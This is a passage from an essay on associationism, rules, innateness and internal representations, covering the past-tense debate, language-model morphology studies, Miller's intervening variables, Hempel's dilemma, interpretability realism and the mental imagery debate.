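The carried 1 also meets the earlier definition of an internal representation, since the child uses it as a record of the columns already added and can get it wrong. A follower of Suppes may prefer to call it a covert response, as Hull might have done with his inner chain. But the theory doesn't work without it, whatever it is called, so anyone who uses the theorem to defend the association thesis has to accept the structure claim.

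It also doesn't answer the mirror-image argument, because no finite automaton can recognize mirror-image strings of every length. Suppose a machine has 1,000 states. With a two-letter alphabet, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible first halves of ten letters, so at least two of them, u and v, leave the machine in the same state. If the reverse of u follows each, the machine must accept both strings or reject both. But u followed by its reverse is a mirror image, and v followed by the reverse of u is not, so the machine gets one of them wrong.

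Defenders of Suppes can reply that people cannot handle mirror-image strings of unlimited length either. They lose track of long ones, and they can hardly follow a sentence with the same nested pattern, such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". A finite automaton can handle strings with halves of up to twenty letters, but it would need more than a million states, and the learner would have to acquire links for each of them. A person who grasps the rule can apply it to a longer string with a pencil and enough paper. The serious objection to the stimulus-response model is that it would need far too much training to learn what people learn quickly.

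Neural networks fall on both sides of this dispute. Their hidden activations are not terms in anyone's description of the behavior, so a network with hidden layers is not associationist by Bever, Fodor and Garrett's definition, even if it learns only through small corrections to its weights. But training doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a procedure that works for strings of any length. In 2022 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. On tasks such as reversing a string, networks with an added stack memory, in which the last item stored is the first retrieved, generalized to the longer strings, but ordinary recurrent networks and transformers didn't. Much as a person can use a pencil, a current language model can get around this limit by writing a short program that reverses the string.

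### The past-tense debate

The English past tense became the main test of the claim about rules because it has both a productive pattern (walk, walked) and about 180 exceptions (go, went). Children often say "came" correctly at first, then sometimes say "comed", and later return to "came". The usual explanation was that they memorize some forms, discover the rule, apply it too widely, and finally learn the exceptions.

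In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland produced a similar curve with a network that had no built-in rule. It had 460 input units for the sound of the verb's stem and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, with adjustable connections between them and no hidden layer. The units stood for features of overlapping triples of sounds, an idea Rumelhart and McClelland adapted from Wickelgren's reply to Lashley. The network first trained on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then on 410 more, most of them regular. Its performance on the irregular verbs fell when training on the new verbs began, and then recovered. The network used the same connections for regular and irregular verbs.

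Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique in 1988. They found that the network made mistakes on about a third of the regular verbs it hadn't trained on, including some mistakes that no child makes, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". The fall and recovery came from the sudden change in the training verbs, but there is no evidence that parents suddenly change the proportion of irregular verbs they use. The network also had only the sounds of verbs as input, so it couldn't give different past tenses to verbs that sound the same, such as "ring" (rang) and "wring" (wrung).

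Pinker and Prince also objected that the network could learn some patterns too easily. It could have learned to reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", as easily as to copy the word and add an ending. No human language forms a tense by reversing words. A theory of how people learn language should explain why some patterns come naturally to them and others don't.

The wider criticism was a dilemma, which *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) traces to Fodor, Pinker and their coauthors. If a network has no structured symbols, it can't explain why people who understand "Mary loves John" also understand "John loves Mary". If it does have them, it only describes how the brain's hardware carries out rules psychologists already knew about.

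Pinker later defended a compromise in which a rule produces regular forms and a memory that generalizes by similarity produces irregular ones. In 1993 he and Sandeep Prasada asked people to judge past tenses of invented verbs. People rated irregular forms such as "splung" for "spling" higher the more the verb resembled real irregular verbs, while their ratings of regular forms depended much less on resemblance to real regular verbs, as the compromise predicts. But in 2003 Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that people also prefer regular endings more strongly for verbs that sound like groups of reliably regular ones. They explained this with many small rules of differing reliability, which makes a rule look much more like a summary of similar examples.

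Better networks have removed many of the original failures. In 2018, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used a modern recurrent network that learned nearly all the verbs in a fixed training set, regular and irregular, and almost always inflected new regular verbs correctly. In 2019, Maria Corkery and colleagues found that the inflections it favored for invented verbs varied with its random starting point and didn't match people's preferences very well. So networks can produce the right forms without a built-in rule. Whether they generalize as people do, and whether what they have learned should be called a rule, are separate questions.

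### Rules or analogy in language models

Accuracy can't show whether a model uses rules, because on regular patterns a rule and an analogy usually give the same answer, as they did for "wug". Valentin Hofmann and colleagues therefore studied a pattern that varies. English turns adjectives into nouns by adding -ness or -ity. Adjectives in -ish nearly always take -ness and those in -able usually take -ity, but adjectives in -ous and -ive are less predictable. In a 2025 paper, Hofmann's group gave the language model GPT-J (about six billion parameters) 200 invented adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and recorded which ending it preferred.

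They chose GPT-J because its training text is public. This allowed them to fit two simpler models to the words it had seen. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner, which extracts rules and scores each by how often it works. The other works by analogy. In simplified form, its probability of choosing -ity for a new adjective w is:

P(-ity) = (total similarity of w to known adjectives that take -ity) / (total similarity of w to all known adjectives)

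This is close to Spence's theory, with stored words in place of squares. Suppose the new word has a similarity of 0.8 to one adjective that takes -ity, and 0.3 to each of two that take -ness. The probability of -ity is 0.8/1.4, or 57%. If the first adjective is ten times as common as the others and every occurrence counts separately, the probability rises to 8/8.6, or 93%. This difference in frequency would not affect a rule that counts how many different words follow it.

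For the regular endings, the two simple models predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. For the variable ones, the analogical model did much better. GPT-J's preferences also depended on how often individual words occurred in its training text, even for regular endings, which analogy predicts and rules do not. Counting each word once, however common it was, predicted human judgments better. People seem to generalize from something like a mental dictionary, while GPT-J seems to generalize from every occurrence of a word in its training text.

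This is good evidence against the rules claim for one model and one part of English, but it doesn't show that language models never learn rules. The network that did clock arithmetic had learned a method that works for every pair of numbers. The contrast between following rules and comparing examples is also less sharp than it sounds, because similarity depends on the encoding, as it did for Spence's critics. A learner that uses only a word's last sound would behave as if it followed a rule, even if it worked by comparing examples.

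Millière reports research that supports an intermediate position. Classical rules need variables, slots that can hold any item of the right kind. Researchers studying the internal workings of transformers have found mechanisms that bind items to roles in this way, but the roles and items are not fully independent, so the binding is a matter of degree. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a stream of artificial tasks, each with its own small grammar. It then combined new words in new ways about as accurately as people did, and made similar errors, without built-in rules for combining them. Millière concludes that such networks have real but non-classical internal structure, and so needn't be merely implementing a system of rules. Defenders of classical rules can reply that the networks approximate such a system, but then they need to explain what would count against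 their view.

The structure claim has more direct evidence. To choose between "wins" and "win", language models must solve Lashley's problem of keeping track of a distant subject. Millière cites experiments in which researchers read grammatical features from a model's activations, altered them, and changed the model's behavior in predictable ways. In one, Sophie Hao and Tal Linzen altered whether the model BERT represented the subject as singular or plural, which changed the verb form it predicted. The altered state is therefore an internal representation in the same sense as the carried 1.

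In their 2025 paper *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald reject both the view that language models are irrelevant to human language and the view that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. In their view, the models demonstrate that a system can learn complicated grammar gradually from use, with preferences that come in degrees, as some linguists had long proposed. But linguists still need ideas such as subject, agreement and clause to describe what the models have learned and to design tests for it. Hao and Linzen, for example, could not have looked for the subject's number without the idea of a subject. A model's success also doesn't establish which grammar is the right description, since different grammars can generate the same sentences.

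### How much learning needs to start with

The best-known argument for innateness concerns how children learn to form questions. From "The walrus can sing", a child learns to say "Can the walrus sing?" Two rules fit this example: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. They give different results for "The walrus that can sing has eaten", where the first rule produces "Can the walrus that sing has eaten?" Children don't make this mistake, although they hear few sentences that show the first rule is wrong. Chomsky and others argued that children must therefore expect rules that refer to the structure of a sentence rather than the order of its words.

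The evidence from networks is mixed. In 2020 Tom McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen trained several kinds of network on artificial data that fitted both rules, and only those with tree structure built in consistently chose the correct, structural one. In 2023 Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that ordinary transformers can come to prefer the structural rule if training continues long after they have mastered the training examples, which resembles grokking. But when Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on under ten million words of recorded speech to children, the networks' answers were closer to the wrong rule, so it isn't clear that ordinary networks acquire the preference from what children hear.

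Chomsky asked in 1959 what a learner would need in order to find the grammar "from the available data in the available time", so the amount of data matters. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of thirteen. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens (words or parts of words), at least 20,000 times as many. Success on that scale shows that the grammar can be learned from text, but it is weak evidence about what a child must start with.

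Some researchers have therefore trained models on child-sized collections of text. In the first BabyLM challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues organized in 2023, teams could use at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by age thirteen. One test covered many points of grammar by asking models to choose between pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The best entry chose correctly about 85% of the time, roughly as often as Llama 2, while individual people agree with the expected answers about 89% of the time. This weakens but doesn't refute the argument that children couldn't learn most grammar without inborn knowledge of it. The entries could go over the same text many times, and much of that text was written, while a child has to learn from speech. Children also know much of their grammar well before thirteen, when they have heard far fewer words.

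A transformer starts without any English, but its architecture makes some patterns easier to learn than others. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on English and on altered versions of it that resemble no human language. Some versions had shuffled or reversed words, and one placed a verb's ending several words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more easily, although the difference was small for some of the reversals. This result partly answers Pinker and Prince's complaint about "garb", but it also means that a transformer can't serve as an example of a learner without built-in preferences.

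Built-in preferences needn't be rules, either. In 2025 Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths described a network whose initial training on many artificial languages gave it starting weights that favored certain patterns. It could then learn a new artificial language from a few examples. If evolution gave children something similar, the innateness claim would be true, but the rules claim might still be false.

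### A modest associationism

Because these networks learn by small corrections to connections, their success can seem like a late vindication of behaviorism. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) makes a careful case for part of this conclusion, provided that AI systems turn out to be useful models of human learning.

The case rests on supervised learning, in which each training example has a target output. Rothschild points out that systems that look very different all learn this way. A language model's target is the next word in the text. An image generator learns to predict the noise its developers have added to a picture. A program that learns chess gets only wins and losses as feedback, but it can learn to predict how promising a position is, and later positions supply the targets. Associationists had long hoped that one gradual, error-correcting process would explain learning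 in every domain. Rescorla observed that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is nearly identical to the learning rule used in early networks.

Chomsky complained that "reinforcement" had been stretched until it covered everything, and the same might be true of "supervised learning" if the next word, a patch of noise and a guess about a chess position all count as labels. Rothschild anticipates this objection. He grants that one can trivially describe almost any learning problem as supervised, but argues that in these cases the description yields a target precise enough for a real system to learn from. This seems right, because a programmer has to specify the target and the measure of error before training starts, whereas Skinner usually identified the reinforcer after someone had spoken.

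Rothschild qualifies the conclusion in ways that matter for the three claims. A network learns by slowly adjusting its connections, but once trained it may do something much more like reasoning. The architecture also contributes a great deal. Vision networks, for example, process every small region of an image in the same way, and nothing in classical associationism corresponds to that. A single learning process can also operate on inborn representations or with inborn preferences, so its success in many domains doesn't show that the mind starts out blank.

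Rothschild revives the association thesis, or at least a relative of it. Hull and Watson linked stimuli to responses, while training in a deep network mostly changes connections between hidden units, and it can do so only because the error signal reaches them. This kind of associationism needs the internal states that stimulus-response theory tried to do without. Chomsky and Lashley were right that using language requires such states, and researchers can now demonstrate this in networks by changing the states and observing the result. The networks also refute the most common argument for the rules claim, that nothing without built-in rules could use language productively, though people may still follow rules. They have so far done much less to weaken the innateness claim. They have weakened the argument that grammar is unlearnable, but only a learner with a child's experience and known starting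 preferences could show how much must be innate in a child.

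## Whether internal variables are dispensable, useful or real

A theory can need a term that doesn't refer to any real thing. Economists, for example, refer to the average family with 1.9 children, though no such family exists. The internal states that theories of language and learning seem to need may be as real as neurons, or they may be convenient summaries like the average family. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1940s, and the same doubt applies to the "features" that AI researchers report finding inside neural networks.

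### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl pointed out that psychologists were using one name for two kinds of theoretical term. They reserved "intervening variable" for a term that only summarizes observed relations. Hull's habit strength, for example, has no meaning beyond the equations that connect rewarded trials with running speeds and error counts. They used "hypothetical construct" for a term that theorists take to name something that exists inside the organism. Statements about a hypothetical construct go beyond the observed relations, so they can be false even when those relations hold.

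Drive, like habit strength, is an intervening variable. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, written after Hull's 1943 book, reports fair agreement among learning theorists that drive should be classified this way.

Walter Shipley used a hypothetical construct, a wink that nobody had seen, to explain an experiment he published in 1935. *Mediated Generalization and Stimulus Equivalence* (Eilifsen and Arntzen, 2021) describes the experiment. College students heard a buzzer together with a tap on the cheek from a small metal rod, which made them wink. Later they saw a flash of light together with a shock to the finger, which made them pull the finger away. When Shipley sounded the buzzer alone, seven of ten students pulled the finger away, although the buzzer had never accompanied the flash or the shock. Shipley proposed that the shock had also made them wink, so the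 sensation of winking had become a signal to withdraw the finger. In his account, the buzzer then made them wink, and the wink made them withdraw the finger.

The students either winked when they felt the shock or didn't, and we can't tell which by counting withdrawn fingers. Arthur Lumsdaine later repeated the experiment and reported seeing the winks, though only a conference abstract survives.

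MacCorquodale and Meehl also noticed that writers introduce a word as a summary and later use it as the name of a thing. They thought this had happened with psychoanalytic terms such as "libido". The same change in meaning can easily happen with AI. A capability score that summarizes a model's results on fifty benchmarks is an intervening variable. If someone then explains the results by the model's general intelligence, meaning something inside the model, the benchmarks alone are no longer enough to support the claim.

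### Skinner's case and Miller's thirsty rats

Skinner thought that psychology could do without either kind of term. Put in general terms, his argument about deprivation and drinking runs:

1. Psychology aims to predict and control behavior.
2. An experimenter can control behavior only by changing conditions outside the animal.
3. Any inner state that helps to explain behavior itself depends on such conditions.
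4. Laws that connect the conditions directly with behavior therefore achieve the aim, and theories about inner states only delay it.

He added a charge of waste. Scientists eventually overthrow most theories, and then discard most of the research that the theories inspired.

Neal Miller, a Yale psychologist in Hull's tradition, gave the best-known reply to the fourth step in 1959. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting salt solution, and then measure how fast it presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, or how much bitter quinine in the water will stop it from drinking. Without an internal variable, a theorist needs nine links to connect each treatment with each measure. With thirst as an internal variable, six are enough, three from the treatments to thirst and three from thirst to the measures.

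In general, connecting m treatments to n measures takes m × n direct links, or m + n links through one variable. With one treatment and one measure, the variable adds a link, so Skinner's advice was sound for his own example of deprivation and drinking. With two of each, the number of links is the same either way. With ten of each, the variable reduces the number from 100 to 20.

The six links are also more informative than the nine, because they rule out results that the nine allow. In the invented figures below, each measure is proportional to thirst.

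| Treatment | Thirst | Bar presses per minute | Water drunk (ml) | Quinine that stops drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry food | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.02% |
| A day without water | 2 | 20 | 8 | 0.04% |
| Salt injection | 3 | 30 | 12 | 0.06% |

An experimenter who has taken all three measures after dry food, but has counted only bar presses after the other two treatments, can calculate the remaining four figures. If the injected rats press 30 times a minute but drink only 6 ml, no single value of thirst fits both figures. Even if the relations aren't proportional, as long as pressing always rises with thirst, two treatments that produce the same rate of pressing must also produce the same drinking and the same tolerance for quinine.

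Miller knew that such a test can fail. In 1950 he and two colleagues reported on rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus. These rats ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, but they pressed a bar less to get food and stopped eating sooner when it tasted bitter. So the damage had raised hunger by one measure and lowered it by two others. A theorist could still keep hunger as a variable by adding a separate effect of the damage on when a meal ends, but with each such addition, the variable simplifies the theory less.

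A common variable should also make responses correlate among rats that have had the same treatment. Suppose a day without water makes half the rats thirsty. Thirsty rats press the bar with probability 0.9 and drink with probability 0.9, and the others do each with probability 0.1. Half the rats will then press and half will drink, and 41% will do both (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01). If deprivation acted on pressing and drinking separately, only 25% would do both. An experimenter who recorded only pressing would see half the rats press in either case. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2018) argues in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* that data on one stimulus and one response can't separate a model with an internal variable from a model without it, but data on two responses may. The correlation needn't come from thirst, since some rats may be livelier than others.

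What if the simpler model fits the data a little worse? In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober recommends the Akaike information criterion, a formula that estimates how well a model will predict new data once someone has fitted it to old data:

score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

The direct model has nine adjustable numbers, one for each link. The thirst model in the table has six links but only five adjustable numbers, because the unit of thirst is arbitrary and one number can be fixed at will. The direct model therefore scores higher only if it makes the data more than e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as the thirst model does.

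Sober applies the formula to experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The subordinate tended to go for food that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant, or that the dominant hadn't seen an experimenter hide. One model has six parameters and gives the subordinate separate beliefs about barriers and about who was present. The other is simpler, with two parameters and a single belief about whether the dominant saw the food. Sober doesn't calculate which model the formula would favor. *Snipping or Editing?* recounts that Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk instead appeal to simplicity to reject the belief about seeing. They argue that a chimpanzee that reasons about what its rival has seen also needs rules about the rival's behavior, so a theorist may as well keep the rules and drop the belief.

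A better score would not show that the variable is real. The formula estimates predictive accuracy, and Sober stresses that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck similarly objects that such comparisons show the advantages of a model with intervening variables but provide no way to test for the variables themselves. Sober's *Black box inference* (1998) had proposed an empirical test of models with and without them, but evidence that something lies between stimulus and response does little to identify it.

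Physiologists went on to look for a physical basis for thirst. Minamimoto, Yamada and colleagues (2012), in *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation to obtain water rewards in monkeys*, examined the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood as a candidate for the variable. But *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* lists two bodily signals that control drinking, concentrated blood and a loss of fluid outside the cells, and describes how the field has moved from single factors to networks across the whole brain. The animal's appetite for salt separates the two signals, because an animal that has lost fluid volume comes to want salt, while one whose blood is too concentrated avoids it. So thirst turned out to be more than a summary, but the physiological findings don't match the single variable in Miller's diagram.

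### The theoretician's dilemma

Miller's argument leaves an opening for a patient behaviorist, who may not mind writing out nine links. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel took up Skinner's reasoning in 1958 and turned it into a general argument against theoretical terms, which he called the theoretician's dilemma:

1. The purpose of theoretical terms is to connect observable facts with one another.
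2. Either they achieve this purpose or they don't.
3. If they don't, science doesn't need them.
4. If they do, then laws connect the observable facts directly, and science needs only those laws.
5. So science never needs theoretical terms.

In 1953 the logician William Craig proved something very close to the fourth premise, which assumes that a replacement is always available. His theorem applies to any theory whose axioms a computer could list and whose vocabulary is divided into observational and theoretical terms. For any such theory, there is another set of axioms that uses only the observational terms, that a computer can recognize, and that has exactly the same observational consequences.

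In Craig's construction, a computer lists every consequence of the original theory that contains only observational terms. The new axioms are the first item on the list as it stands, the second written twice ("B and B"), the third written three times, and so on. To check whether a sentence is an axiom, the computer counts the repetitions, say 40, and compares the repeated part with the fortieth item on its list.

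The standard reply is that the theorem is correct but the substitute is no use to a scientist. It has infinitely many axioms, summarizes nothing, and could not be written without the original theory. It also suggests no new predictions. If someone discovers a drug that halves drive, Hull's theory immediately implies that rats on the drug will run more slowly, press less and give up sooner. Someone with only the substitute would have to discover each effect separately.

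Hempel's own objection goes further by attacking the first premise. Suppose we count "white phosphorus" as a theoretical term, and our whole theory is that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at 30°C. The theory doesn't imply that whatever has the first three properties will catch fire, since other substances might share them. It has no observational consequences beyond truths of logic, so Craig's substitute is empty. Yet a chemist with a sample that smelled of garlic, dissolved in turpentine and burned the skin would reasonably infer that it was white phosphorus and keep it cool. Theoretical terms support probable inferences like this one, and Craig's theorem doesn't preserve them.

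An instrumentalist, who regards a theory's internal states as tools for prediction, can accept all of these replies. They show that scientists are better off with theoretical terms, but a term can be useful without referring to a real thing, as "the average family" is.

Neural networks give the dilemma an unusual twist. Many are built from the operation max(0, ·), like the two-lamp network described earlier. As Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, such a network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A list of the regions and their weights is therefore a complete input-output theory. For the two-lamp network, if s is the total brightness, the list has two lines:

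y = s, if s is at most 1

y = 2 − s, if s is more than 1

This list is as short as the original description, so anyone who cares only about that network's output can drop its hidden activations, h₁ and h₂, without losing anything. For a large language model, the corresponding list would be impractically long, and a theorist could get it only from the network itself.

But suppose someone holds h₂ at 0 in the small network. With both lamps on, the output is now 2 instead of 0, and the two-line theory can't predict this because it doesn't include h₂. Skinner's second premise is false for networks, since experimenters can control a network's behavior by setting its internal variables. Hempel's dilemma changes too. Researchers can read hidden activations directly, so these belong with the observable facts that theoretical terms are supposed to connect. The claim that an activation represents something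 remains theoretical.

### Kendler's blind alley

In a 1952 article, Howard Kendler called the question "What is learned?" a theoretical blind alley, and he thought psychologists had wasted years on it. He held that both of the usual answers, Tolman's maps and Hull's stimulus-response connections, were shorthand for relations between training and later performance, so asking which one the rat had really acquired mistook shorthand for an object in the rat. The same attitude appears later in Logan's *The Basic Learning Processes*, a glossary for the field, which defines theoretical constructs as referring to "imaginary objects or events".

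Kendler had a point about much of the dispute over latent learning, in which each side kept adjusting its theory to fit the other side's results. The sunburst maze is different because the two answers to "What is learned?" predict different choices. Kendler could reply that experimenters can find out which path the rat will take without asking what is inside the rat. That reply is fair for rats in 1952, but less convincing for the network that learned clock arithmetic, because Nanda's group answered "What is learned?" by examining the network's internals. They found that it used rotations. That answer would have been wrong if the network had used a table of memorized sums, even if its outputs had been the same.

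### Fodor, Dennett, Egan and Ramsey

Jerry Fodor defended the strongest realism about internal representations. In a 1987 book, he imagined a stranger phoning to invite him to lecture. If Fodor says he will be on the three o'clock flight on Tuesday, the stranger can predict where he will be several days later without knowing anything about his brain. Fodor argued that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires lets us predict behavior this well because it is largely true. In his view, people have inner states that have content, cause behavior, and are built from parts, much as sentences are.

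Some AI researchers look for states in language models that meet a standard like Fodor's. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe how researchers test a candidate for belief, such as a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers check whether the candidate is usually accurate, is logically consistent, works across subjects and is used by the model. Friedman and Duede object that a state could pass all these tests without being a belief. A lawyer, for example, may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when the practical stakes change, while acceptance shifts with the stakes, and a probe trained on labeled statements can't distinguish them.

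Daniel Dennett proposed a weaker test in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. Freeborn adds that the description must also predict with a reliability well above chance. Consider a row of 1,000 lamps that alternate between on and off, with ten exceptions. Listing every lamp takes 1,000 binary digits. Stating the rule and the positions of the exceptions takes little more than 100, so the alternation is real despite the exceptions. For Dennett, beliefs are likewise real. Predicting people from their beliefs takes far less information than predicting them from their neurons, and it doesn't require a separate inner object for each belief. Sober quotes Dennett's description of the view as "a mild and intermediate form of realism".

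By Dennett's standard, Miller's thirst is a real pattern if five numbers can replace nine, regardless of what physiologists find in the blood. By the same standard, a network can represent something in some situations but not in others. Freeborn argues that this is typical. In his view, deep learning systems capture real patterns in the world, but their competence often consists of locally reliable fragments that don't combine into a few general principles.

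Frances Egan separates the internal state that does the representing, which philosophers call the vehicle, from what it represents, which they call the content. Fodor kept the two together. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that AI researchers use "feature" for both. Egan, in work published since the 1990s, is a realist about vehicles and the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. She treats everyday content, such as "edge" or "face", as a gloss that scientists add to show how the computation helps the organism in its surroundings. On this view, it is a fact about the two-lamp network that h₁ is the sum of its inputs, but "total light" is a gloss. If we connected the same network to two microphones, we would call h₁ "total loudness".

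Egan's account fits small networks very well. It fits less well when the choice of gloss affects what researchers find. Friedman and Duede mention a network trained on the board game Othello. Probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled the squares as black and white or as belonging to the current player and the opponent. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. It is also evidence against treating content as a free choice, because one description matched the network's activations better than the other.

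William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that a state should be called a representation only if it functions as one. The firing pin of a rifle moves when someone pulls the trigger, so its motion carries information about the trigger, and the rifle works because of this connection. But we can fully explain the rifle by treating the pin as a link in a causal chain, and calling it a representation of the trigger adds nothing. Ramsey thought that many of the "detectors" in neuroscience and in neural networks were like the firing pin. He did accept maps and models as representations, because a system uses them as stand-ins for things whose structure they match. He concluded that psychology was moving away from representations while still using the word.

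The three-part definition given at the start is easier to satisfy than Ramsey's, since the bent strip in a thermostat meets it but would fail his. The taxi model's map probably satisfies both, because the model uses the map and the map's structure roughly matches that of the streets. The goal compass looks more like one of Ramsey's detectors.

### True decompositions and useful tools

These disagreements affect what interpretability researchers try to do. A network's activations have no labels or obvious boundaries, so researchers must first divide them into parts. A common hypothesis is that features correspond to directions in activation space, and that a layer can hold more features than it has units because these directions are only nearly perpendicular. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries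 from a large dictionary.

The ambitious program searches for the parts that a network really has. Williams and colleagues attribute the phrase "carving neural networks at their joints" to Sharkey and colleagues. In late 2025 Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the aim of fully understanding how networks work. This aim is attractive because researchers who know the actual mechanism can expect their explanation to hold in untested situations.

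In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, said it was moving away from complete reverse engineering. It planned to start from problems that matter for safety, judge methods by measurable success on concrete tasks, and try the simplest method first. Earlier that year, the team had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at recognizing unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests.

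A researcher can judge methods by results and still believe that features exist, so pragmatism is not the same as instrumentalism, nor is ambition the same as realism. Engineers who choose a thermometer for its reliability don't thereby doubt that temperature exists. Realism also doesn't require a single correct decomposition. Williams and colleagues reject that idea, arguing that biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without having to decide which is the true level. They want to judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, but they still insist that explanations describe causes, which is more than a strict instrumentalist would require.

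How well an internal variable works on one task is weak evidence about whether it exists. A sparse autoencoder's feature may correspond to something the network uses, even if a probe trained to recognize harmful requests does so better. The probe may do well because harmful requests tend to share a tone or vocabulary, in which case its direction summarizes the test data. Pragmatic research provides better evidence when a direction found for one purpose also works for several unrelated ones, because coincidence is then a poor explanation.

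### From summary to existing thing

Every direction in activation space exists in a trivial sense, since anyone can calculate how far an activation lies along it. There are infinitely many directions, and the rest of the network has no special response to most of them. A realist about a particular feature has to show that later computation uses the feature's direction as a unit, and that the direction's effects make sense given what it supposedly represents.

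Miller's diagram shows one way to do this. Suppose researchers label a direction "the reply should be in French". A French question should activate it, and so should an English question that asks for an answer in French, or a system instruction about French customers. The direction should affect the language of the next word, the model's answer when someone asks which language it is about to use, and the model's punctuation, since French puts a space before a question mark. If researchers then strengthen the direction, which Miller couldn't do with thirst, all three effects should shift together, and an equally large change in a random direction should do little. If only the next word changes, the label is too broad. Researchers can also check the model's mistakes. When the direction becomes active for no good reason, the model should wrongly answer an English speaker in French.

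Agreement between independent methods would also help show that features are real. Some physicists and chemists regarded atoms as a convenient fiction until Jean Perrin showed, around 1910, that about a dozen different ways of counting molecules gave nearly the same number. Features don't yet generally have this kind of support. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of a Llama 3 model from different random starting points, and in a large dictionary only about 30% of the features matched. Those features are better candidates for being real than the rest, though two runs of one method are much less independent than Perrin's methods were.

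This evidence is mainly about the vehicle, and evidence about content is harder to get. To tell belief from acceptance, Friedman and Duede want researchers to combine internal tools with tests of behavior across many settings, changing the evidence in some and the practical stakes in others. Behavior won't always be enough, because theories with quite different representations can make the same predictions, as John Anderson argued in 1978. A direction can therefore pass every test of whether the network uses it and still be mislabeled, as h₁ would be if we called it the number of lamps that are on.

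## When behavior cannot decide between two representations

In the 1970s, psychologists who agreed that people have internal representations began to argue about their form. The longest argument was over mental images. To count the windows in your home from memory, you will probably picture one room after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* distinguishes this experience, which few people now deny, from the representation that may cause it. Stephen Kosslyn and others held that the representation is like a picture, with its parts laid out in something like space. Zenon Pylyshyn and others held that it is a description in an abstract code, in which one item might mean that the kitchen has two windows. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavior alone could never settle the dispute.

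### Rotating objects and scanning maps

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight people pairs of drawings of objects, each made of ten cubes joined in a bent chain, and asked them whether the two drawings showed the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. When the objects were the same, response time rose linearly with the angle between them, from about one second at 0 degrees to more than four at 180. People seemed to turn a mental image of one object at a constant speed until it lined up with the other.

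Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser published their map-scanning experiments in 1978, and the textbook chapter *Theories of Mental Representation* uses them to ask whether the two theories make different predictions. People memorized a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks. They then pictured the map, fixed their attention on one landmark, heard the name of another, and pressed a button when they had scanned to it. The farther apart the landmarks were on the map, the longer people took. This seemed to favor pictures over lists of facts, because only a picture contains distances to cross.

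Pylyshyn objected that the experimenters had told people to imagine scanning. Anyone who understands that instruction knows that looking across a long distance takes longer than looking across a short one, and can wait accordingly. He called this tacit knowledge, because people may use it without being able to state it. On his view, the response times reflect what people know about seeing and would be the same whatever the format of the image. He also reported that when people pictured a map and gave the compass direction from one place to another, distance did not affect their response times.

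Tacit knowledge is a less convincing explanation of an experiment that Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker published in 1982. People saw a few dots, which vanished, and then an arrow in the empty field. They had to say whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been. Nobody told them to form an image or scan it, but their response times still rose with the distance from the arrow to the dot.

Even if people scan and rotate something, it need not be a picture. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had argued that a description should be especially easy to turn by 180 degrees, because one could swap left with right and top with bottom, whereas people are slower at 180 degrees than at 45. Anderson replied that a computer can also turn a stored picture by 180 degrees in one step, as easily as by one degree. A picture theorist therefore has to add the assumption that mental pictures turn only a little at a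 time. Someone who prefers descriptions can just as well make the same assumption about the angle in a description.

### Anderson's argument

Anderson then made the point general. A theory of the kind he considered has three sorts of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus s into an internal state. A transformation, T, turns one internal state into another. Decoding, D, turns a state into a response. The response to s is therefore:

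D(T(E(s)))

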